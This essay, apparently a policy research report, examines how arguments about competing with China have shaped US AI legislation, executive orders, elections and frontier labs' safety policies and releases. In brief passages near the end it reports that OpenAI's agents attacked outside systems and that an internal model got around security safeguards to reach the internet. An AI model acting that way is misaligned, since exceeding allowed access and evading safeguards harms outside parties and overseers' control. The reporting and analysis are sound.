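The same rules are much weaker evidence of whether Beijing would slow down at the frontier, because they mostly govern what chatbots tell the public. The 2023 measures exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public, so a lab can train as large a model as its chips allow. A government framework on AI safety, revised in September 2025, warns that people could lose control of AI, but it is not binding.

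Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 are better evidence, because they protected Chinese chipmakers but hurt Chinese AI labs. Chinese leaders will evidently hold their AI companies back when they see a good enough reason, so Bessent is wrong to treat a Chinese refusal as certain. We don't yet know whether an agreement with the United States would be one.

### How each side could check

The most detailed proposal for a joint slowdown comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that considers superintelligence likely to be fatal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research, but keep today's AI in use. Verification is central to the plan because the two governments don't trust each other.

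Each country can already check some of what the other is doing without its permission. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, with cooling, draws about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, so satellites can find the building and its power supply. Customs records and chip sales give a rough idea of how many chips a country has. Governments can test any model a company releases. Spies and defectors might reveal the rest, though China's travel limits on AI researchers make that harder.

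These methods count computers well but reveal little about what the computers are used for. A treaty limiting the number of chips would be fairly easy to check, but it would also restrict ordinary commercial use. Pacing as Parrack defines it limits only research, so inspectors would have to see inside the data centre to tell research from commercial use.

Larsen and Dean suggest doing this by having each company regularly disclose how it divides its compute between research, customers and safety, with an independent auditor checking the figures. Amodei proposes a similar task for embedded evaluators. American companies may be willing to admit an American auditor, but a two-country agreement would need Chinese inspectors, or someone Beijing trusts, to examine records in California that would be worth stealing. China would face the same difficulty with American inspectors in Hangzhou.

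Research that uses little compute would be even harder to police. A small team might find a better training method with a few hundred chips, too few to detect by satellite. Limits on large training runs would therefore become less effective over time, as better methods let developers do more with smaller clusters.

A slowdown shorter than America's lead could begin without any of these inspections. American officials would need to know only whether Chinese models were catching up, which testers can estimate within weeks of a public release. If the gap shrank too much, American labs could move chips back from serving customers to research. This approach would fail if Beijing kept its best models secret, since officials might not notice the lead shrinking until it was gone.

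## How the argument has affected American policy

Citing competition with China has helped AI companies most when they asked for things officials already wanted to give them, such as faster permits for data centres. It has done much less to stop safety laws. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one, and in September 2026 President Trump signed an accord on AI safety with the leading companies, though he had just dismissed calls for a slowdown.

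It is hard to tell whether the argument changed a decision or a politician merely repeated it. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* calls the race an "all-purpose card" that can support almost any position. The best evidence comes from similar decisions that turned out differently, and from requests that politicians refused even though they accepted the argument behind them.

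### A veto and a signature in California

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take safety measures. Developers would have been liable if they neglected those measures and their technology caused major harm. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

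Opponents of California's AI regulation bill often brought up China. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website that said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's author that clear federal rules would help America keep its advantage over countries like China. Business groups asked for a veto in a letter published by CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, arguing that the bill "opens the door for other countries to dominate the future of AI".

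The bill's opponents rarely made China their main objection, however. In its letter to the bill's author, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) said Chinese companies were catching up rapidly, but gave far more space to the costs for start-ups, the risk of perjury charges, the bill's vagueness and whether it was constitutional.

The legislators were not persuaded and passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

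Shortly before the veto, Newsom expressed concern about competition, saying "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). But he was talking about California's lead, and a company that leaves California for Texas doesn't necessarily benefit China. Newsom (2024) did not mention China in the veto message. He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of the models it covered.

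Some of SB 1047's supporters did not believe Newsom. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which relies on anonymous sources among those supporters, suggests that he was repaying donors. The investor Ron Conway, who reportedly lobbied against the bill, had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive the 2021 recall election. Repaying donors is a plausible motive, but nobody has shown that it decided the matter.

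A year later, OpenAI made a stronger version of the argument to the same governor. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) told Newsom that Chinese companies would probably ignore state laws and would benefit from rules that burdened their American competitors. He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulation had held back California's aerospace industry. He wanted California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

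Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. DeepSeek had released R1 between the two decisions, which made the Chinese threat more believable than it had been in 2024. If that threat had been the deciding reason for the veto, Newsom should have been even more willing to veto SB 53.

SB 53 is milder than SB 1047 and does not create the liability that companies had fought in the earlier bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, whereas it had stopped short of fully endorsing SB 1047. Arguments about competition with China may have helped produce the milder law, but so did objections about liability and start-ups, which would have applied even if China had no AI industry.

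### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Trump issued his executive order against state AI laws that December, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act later the same month.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The industry's lobbying therefore had some effect, but companies had also complained about having to follow different rules in different states, an objection unrelated to competition with China. From January 2027, the act will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to report a critical incident within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

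OpenAI stopped resisting when Illinois considered SB 315, a bill similar to the laws in California and New York. Lehane publicly supported it nine months after his letter about the Space Race. He said that if enough big states passed similar laws, they would "de facto create a national standard". Anthropic supported the bill too. The governor signed it in July, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

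Axios suggested that the companies had accepted state laws because a national standard was much harder to get. OpenAI may also have cared more about consistency than about the rules themselves. Either way, OpenAI dropped its opposition while Chinese models were still only months behind, so the Chinese threat cannot have been its main reason for opposing state laws.

### What companies got from the AI Action Plan

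The AI Action Plan of July 2025 included much of what companies had said was needed to beat China. It called for fewer regulatory barriers, faster approval of infrastructure, more government purchases of AI, and pressure on states not to regulate it. OpenAI had requested some version of each that March.

But the administration had chosen its direction before OpenAI wrote. Trump ordered the plan three days after taking office, and his order already described American dominance in AI as the goal. In a passage that did not mention China, the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal President Biden's AI order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". David Sacks later used DeepSeek's R1 to justify the repeal, but R1 came out the same day as the repeal and can hardly have caused it.

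Copyright is a better test of the argument's influence, because OpenAI's request would have taken something away from other Americans. When Trump presented the plan, he said AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article and book their models learn from, and pointed out that China doesn't pay. The president had accepted OpenAI's argument, but the plan contained nothing on copyright.

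He could not have granted the request alone, because Congress writes copyright law and the courts decide what counts as fair use. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled largely in favour of Anthropic and Meta on training, for reasons unrelated to China. One of them, William Alsup, held that Anthropic's training was fair use but that its library of pirated books was not. The company later settled with authors for $1.5 billion.

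The other judge, Vince Chhabria, called it ridiculous to suggest, much as OpenAI had, that losing copyright cases would stop the technology. He said companies that expect to earn billions or even trillions of dollars from it would find a way to pay. He also thought that training without permission would often be illegal, and that the authors suing Meta had lost because they made the wrong arguments.

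### Permits and power for data centres

The argument has been most successful in Washington on data centres. On the day the White House released the Action Plan, Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for large data centres. Six months earlier, Biden had signed an order that offered federal land for AI data centres and clean power plants. Their agreement on this is significant because they disagreed about AI safety and energy. Axios reporters found that every background conversation with Biden's senior advisers came back to China, according to Transformer.

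China may have made the orders more urgent, but both presidents had other reasons to sign them. Construction brings jobs and investment, and Trump wanted to build more gas and coal power plants anyway.

The argument has failed badly with people who live near data centres. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that in November 2026 voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that this opposition also helped shape important races for office. Companies had expected this anger, and in March seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, signed a White House pledge not to pass the costs of data centres on to consumers.

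Residents were understandably unmoved, since they would have to live with the noise and perhaps higher electricity bills, while the whole country would share any advantage over China. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary moratoriums might affect about 45% of planned American data centre capacity, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). If that happens, local voters will have slowed commercial scaling far more than any state safety law.

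### Attempts to override state laws

Preemption is the policy that companies have most often justified by competition with China, and Congress has repeatedly failed to pass it.

| Date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years | Passed the House, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Late 2025 | Add preemption to the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
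| December 2025 | Executive order against state AI laws | Trump signed it, but an order cannot repeal state laws |
| June 2026 | Override some state laws for three years and set federal rules | Not passed before the election |
| September 2026 | Override state laws and let Washington block unsafe models | Not passed before the election |

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the Senate effort to preempt state AI laws in 2025. At an Axios summit that September, he argued that the country that won the race would see its values prevail in AI. Few Republicans would have disagreed, but some opposed preemption because they did not believe that beating China required it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect children online and preserve her state's law against AI imitations of musicians, and 17 Republican governors wanted to keep their power to regulate.

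Trump's December order went as far as he could without Congress. It set up a Justice Department team to sue states and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from those with burdensome AI laws. California's SB 53 still took effect in January 2026.

By 2026, supporters of preemption had to offer more in return for it. The bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have put existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). The Senate draft of September would have gone further by imposing a legal duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI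 bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

That exchange would have been bad for a company that wanted preemption to avoid regulation. Hashim expects the new Congress, which Democrats will control, to pass a stronger bill in early 2027, with mandatory testing and narrower preemption. This is one journalist's forecast, and Trump would still have to sign the bill.

### Oversight from the White House

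In May 2026, Trump postponed an executive order on AI safety and oversight. In the one he signed on 2 June, he asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). If he postponed the May order because he feared losing ground to China, that fear delayed oversight by a month at most. The requested assessment period is also the kind of delay that the competitiveness argument is meant to prevent.

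The administration drafted an order to create a body through which AI companies would regulate themselves, but the draft had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Fear of China can evidently lead to restrictions that American companies don't want. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models at the same time, despite an outcry from Nvidia and other technology companies.

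In mid-September Trump played down the need for checks on AI and said he did not want to give up America's edge over China (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) thought significant safety legislation was unlikely before a major incident. On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.

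Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX soon agreed to deadlines under the accord. They are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

Several things could explain why Trump accepted the commitments after speaking so strongly against a slowdown. OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, an election was five weeks away, and most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The commitments are also voluntary and do not limit how quickly a company can build. Trump's position was more consistent than it looks, because he had used China as a reason to reject a slower pace but not to reject audits.

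### Google and the waiver for safety talks

Google used the argument in its own antitrust case. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, found that the company had illegally monopolised internet search, and the Justice Department then asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser. In early 2025 Google cited national security in urging the Trump administration to drop the proposed sale. It also said publicly that the government's proposals would hold back American innovation during a global race with China.

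The Justice Department kept asking for the sale of Chrome, but it dropped a demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies after Anthropic, which Google partly owns, objected that this would hurt its business. In September 2025 Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome, partly because Google had not used the browser to impose its illegal contracts. He also noted that chatbots such as ChatGPT had become serious competitors to search engines. The rise of its American competitors helped Google more than the threat from China did.

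National security did influence one detail of the ruling. Mehta ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but not with any that pose a risk to national security.

In 2026 Dario Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let AI companies discuss safety, because he feared that an agreement to slow down together might break the law. Sam Altman replied that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown was itself an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

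Technology companies had spent years telling Washington that antitrust enforcement would help China, but the same argument can also be used against Amodei's request. An official who believes America must go as fast as possible has good reason to protect a large company from being broken up, and equally good reason to deny several companies permission to slow down together.

### What senators heard from the industry

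Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) is the most detailed study of how the argument might spread in Congress. Leach analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted passages by theme and found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators shared: that AI has tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building technology that promotes American values. She calls the last of these "AI nationalism".

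The head of a company that detects deepfakes warned senators against copying China's state-driven approach to regulation. Nvidia's chief scientist asked them to weigh security risks against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said China was making AI reinforce the values of its Communist Party, and that he wanted American AI to strengthen democracy and open markets.

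Leach concludes that senators took up the connection after industry representatives had laid it out, but her examples do not establish that order. Coons spoke at the first hearing, Nvidia's scientist at the third, and the deepfake executive at the fifth. Coons might have heard the idea earlier from lobbyists or formed his own view of China. Leach also does not count how often each theme came up or compare senators' views before and after the testimony.

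Some senators still supported regulation after the hearings. In September 2023 the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to get a licence from an independent body. Blumenthal had said at a hearing that he did not expect a pause in AI development, but he evidently thought strict rules were possible without one.

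### Advertisements, elections and polls

Companies have also taken the argument to voters. Costigan's *Why Do We Need AGI?* describes an advertisement from the American Edge Project, a group backed by Meta, in which a man who runs a small coffee company in Seattle says that some politicians are "creating unnecessary fear about AI that will only empower China". The group's advertisements ran during the 2024 presidential debate between Trump and Biden, so the message reached a wide audience, though this doesn't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

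In the 2026 midterm elections, AI companies and their investors funded super PACs, campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network favouring faster development was Leading the Future. One of its stated aims was to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave another $25 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to an organisation behind a rival network, Public First, which favours binding safety rules.

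The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. They spent $21.3 million for or against him, out of the $50.7 million they spent in all the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an analysis by The Intercept. Bores lost the primary in June.

Bores's defeat was not clearly a victory for the competitiveness argument. Transformer reported that Leading the Future attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a charge that fits poorly with the group's concern about American power. Its strategists apparently thought that Democratic voters in Manhattan cared more about Palantir's work for immigration enforcement than about China. His defeat also came after the RAISE Act had become law.

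Leading the Future then lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage lists: a Senate seat in South Carolina and House seats in Montana and North Carolina. It had won some primaries by large margins, but partly by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. For example, it spent $747,550 on Chris Gober, who won a Texas primary outright. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes cryptocurrency groups using the same tactic to inflate their win rates and frighten members of Congress.

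Candidates who wanted stricter rules did not always win either. The Democrats Public First backed won, but most of its Republicans lost. Two other groups together opposed ten candidates in the general election, some for their links to AI money, and all ten lost. Most of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage therefore warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the national swing.

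In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim still thinks AI decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures. Both could be right, since some voters who were angry about a data centre might have voted for a Democrat anyway. The losses will probably make members of Congress less afraid of Leading the Future, but they provide little evidence of whether voters believed its claims about China.

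The argument's effect is also hard to isolate with polls, because the answers depend so much on the wording. Opponents of SB 1047 published a poll whose questions the bill's supporters considered badly slanted. In a poll using a neutral description that people from both sides had agreed on, Californians supported the bill by 62% to 25%.

In 2025, Gallup surveyed Americans with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America against China. Eighty percent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development, and only 9% wanted AI developed as fast as possible. The question did not mention China, and some people might have answered differently if it had. Researchers could test this by asking two groups the same question and mentioning China to only one.

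An older survey suggests that mentioning China might not make much difference. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. Many respondents agreed with both. People who think the United States can compete with China while cooperating with it may also think it can compete while regulating American companies.

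## How the argument has affected the companies' own decisions

American AI companies talk to Washington about China, but most of their own decisions are easier to explain as responses to one another. Their safety policies let them take fewer precautions if competitors are careless, whatever country the competitors are from. They have rearranged their work more for Google's or OpenAI's launches than for DeepSeek's. China has had a clearer effect on which models they give away, whom they refuse to serve and how they justify military work.

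### Safety policies that depend on competitors

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a policy for handling the most dangerous abilities their models might have, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. All three policies take other developers' behaviour into account.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its policy, the Preparedness Framework, saying that OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions limit how far OpenAI could adjust its requirements, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of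 the Future of Life Institute, which works on threats from advanced AI.

OpenAI introduced the clause three months after DeepSeek released R1 and a month after sending the White House a letter about China. But the clause covers any developer, so it would apply to Elon Musk's xAI as much as to DeepSeek.

In the first version of its safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it broadened the exception. If any other developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because its model would then add little to the risk.

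In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy around the problem of pausing alone. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will not promise to follow alone. For example, it recommends that any developer whose AI can automate AI research should be able to show that even thieves backed by a leading state could not steal the model. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, which is a much easier promise to keep.

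PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. Anthropic conceded that it did not yet face the situation it feared, in which one company pauses and reckless ones take over.

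Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model that can automate AI research. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk of catastrophe. A single careless developer close enough behind would release Anthropic from both promises, though the company says it might pause anyway. American labs are almost certainly close enough, while Chinese labs, at four to eight months behind, may or may not be, depending on what "soon" means.

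Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses similar reasoning. Google argues that some precautions do society much less good unless the whole industry takes them. When deciding whether a dangerous model is safe enough to release, it may consider that equally capable models with few safeguards are already public, so its own would add little risk. Google DeepMind (2025) went further in the February 2025 version, warning that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

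The argument about added risk can be correct for each release and still lead to a bad result. If five companies release similar models, each can truthfully claim that the other four have already created most of the risk. Although none of these clauses mentions China, the argument also gives China an indirect influence on American safety, because an American company could cite a Chinese open-weight model with weak safeguards to justify a less cautious release.

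### Launch dates

On 27 January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 caused a stock market panic in which Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in value, and Altman wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. The table compares what happened next with responses to American competitors.

| Competitor's move | Response |
|---|---|
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 | Google's managers declare a "code red", and Google announces its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023 |
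| Google schedules its developer conference for 14 May 2024 | OpenAI presents GPT-4o on 13 May |
| DeepSeek releases R1 on 20 January 2025 | OpenAI releases o3-mini on 31 January, about when it had planned to |
| Google releases Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 | Altman declares a "code red" about two weeks later, and OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 on 11 December |

OpenAI had said in December 2024 that o3-mini, a small reasoning model, would come out around the end of January, so DeepSeek's R1 is unlikely to have changed the date much. R1 may have affected what OpenAI offered its users, however. OpenAI made o3-mini its first reasoning model available to free users, and soon showed users more of the model's reasoning, as DeepSeek already did.

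Altman responded more drastically to Gemini 3, declaring a "code red" and telling employees to focus on improving ChatGPT and postpone work on advertising and on shopping and health agents. According to The Wall Street Journal, executives overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said that the extra resources had helped, but that the model had been in development for months and the code red did not determine its release date. Even if she is right, OpenAI postponed products that were supposed to earn money because of Google's model.

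The Journal had reported that OpenAI rushed to release GPT-4o before Google's conference, leaving its safety staff only days for testing. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. In February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released competing coding models within minutes of each other.

A few well-known launches cannot prove whom the companies are racing. The companies keep their schedules private, and journalists are more likely to hear about a panic than about a launch that went as planned. American companies also release models so often that some dates would be close together by chance. But they have an obvious reason to watch each other more closely than they watch DeepSeek. A business that pays for ChatGPT can quickly switch to Gemini or Claude, and many American businesses are wary of sending their data to a Chinese service. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) described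 two leading companies competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers to a more capable model.

### Military work

When OpenAI removed its ban on military uses in January 2024, it said that it wanted clearer rules and was already working with the Pentagon's research agency on cybersecurity. It did not cite China. That December, when OpenAI and Anduril announced that they would work together on defences against drones, they warned of an accelerating race between the United States and China.

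On 4 February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons and gave a geopolitical reason. Demis Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership and that "democracies should lead in AI development". Google DeepMind published a new version of its safety framework the same day, but that document referred to other organisations in general and did not distinguish developers by political system.

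Google adopted the weapons ban in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. China had announced its goal of leading the world in AI a year earlier, so competition with China cannot be the whole reason Google dropped the ban in 2025, though Chinese AI had improved a great deal by then and relations had worsened. Money does not fully explain the decision either. The Pentagon contract Google won that July was worth up to $200 million, less than 0.1 per cent of its parent company's annual revenue, although small contracts can lead to larger ones.

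Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies in November 2024, days after Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had used one. Since Meta could not take the model back, it was at least logical to let the American military use it too.

Anthropic also sold to the military, but it kept two restrictions and lost its Pentagon work over them. Its leaders warn about China more than most, yet they did not accept that the threat justified every military use of Claude.

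### Stargate

At the White House on 21 January 2025, OpenAI, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and the software company Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in AI data centres over four years. OpenAI said the project would secure American leadership in AI and help protect the country and its allies.

In March 2024, ten months before DeepSeek released R1 and well before Trump's election, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a $100 billion supercomputer called Stargate. OpenAI already wanted far more compute for its own models and customers, and the Chinese threat later gave it a patriotic argument for the plan.

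The choice of partners and sites also fits a commercial explanation. Stargate's first investors included MGX, a fund backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced a Stargate data centre there. A site in the Gulf helps OpenAI serve foreign customers and spread American AI, which it had told the White House it wanted to do. It does less to increase computing capacity on American soil, which the United States could rely on most in a crisis.

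In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, CNBC reported. Altman had previously spoken of commitments worth about $1.4 trillion over a longer period. OpenAI linked the new target to the revenue it expected. This suggests that OpenAI's customers and investors influence its building plans more than Chinese data centres do. It does not show that the company's worry about China was insincere, because even a sincerely worried company can build only what it can pay for.

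### Giving models away and turning customers away

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg defended Meta's policy of publishing its models' weights. He argued that keeping the weights secret would not stop China, because Chinese spies could steal them anyway, and that closed development might lose America its lead. His business reasons were that Meta lost little revenue by publishing the models, since it did not sell access to them, and that it did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system, as it did on Apple's for mobile phones.

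A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, without publishing the weights, though it hoped to open later versions. Alexandr Wang, who had told Trump that America must win the AI war, led the laboratory.

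Chinese open-weight models were much stronger and more popular in 2026 than in 2024. If beating them had been Meta's main reason for openness, it should have been keener to release Muse Spark's weights than those of the early Llama models. Zuckerberg cited safety, which may explain why Meta became less open. Another likely reason is that Meta was by then spending enormous sums on AI and wanted to earn some of it back.

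In August 2025, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models in more than five years, and Altman told CNBC that competition from Chinese open models had been a factor. This may be the clearest case of Chinese competition changing what OpenAI released. DeepSeek and Alibaba led in open models, where OpenAI had no recent releases, so they were its main competitors in that part of the market.

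Anthropic's views on China have cost it revenue. In September 2025 it stopped selling Claude to any company more than half owned by Chinese companies, even if the customer was based elsewhere. It argued that Beijing could force such customers to share data or help its intelligence services, and that they might use Claude to support the Chinese army or to train competing models. An executive told the Financial Times that the decision would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Its annualized revenue was then about $5 billion, so the loss was probably several per cent of sales.

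The ban also served Anthropic's interests by making distillation harder. But a company that used China only as a talking point would have had little reason to give up so much money, particularly while trying to catch up with OpenAI.

### Anthropic's voluntary limits

In a November 2026 essay, Amodei insisted that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also listed limits Anthropic had accepted without waiting for a law or for other companies.

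- It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable.
- It delayed the full use of one frontier model inside the company and paused the general release of new ones.
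- It moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

The extra staff and time helped Anthropic find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Better security also protects the American lead, so in this respect slowing down helps the United States compete with China.

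ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Amodei called the training delay of at least six weeks substantial, because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. The more immediate risk in delaying is therefore falling behind another American company, since six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over OpenAI but only an eighth to a quarter of a six- to 12-month lead over China.

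Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public. The rise may have had other causes, but it gives little support to the idea that investors punish any company that slows down.

In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of its internal models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Anthropic has also delayed training, but Amodei said that no incident had prompted its decision. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that both companies have acknowledged that such delays hurt them competitively.

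Many people who worry about AI safety were unimpressed. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on self-improving AI (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

The 14-day wait attracted particular criticism, because Amodei himself recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Six 14-day waits would then gain humanity only 84 days. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do, and criticises Amodei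 for refusing to wait longer without guarantees from OpenAI and others.

Over the same six assumed generations, waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. That is longer than Amodei's estimate of the lead over China, so a Chinese company that did not wait might catch up. The lead would shrink by less than the total wait, because Anthropic could continue research with its older models during each wait and Chinese companies would have fewer American advances to copy. Competition with China is therefore a reasonable objection to repeating long waits over several generations, but it is a poor reason for Anthropic to choose 14 days over 60 for its next model.

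Amodei's reason for keeping Anthropic near the front has more to do with American companies than with China. He wants a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices to attract employees and customers. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of those practices, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that the method works to some extent for a company not in the lead. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic to stop trying to be first.
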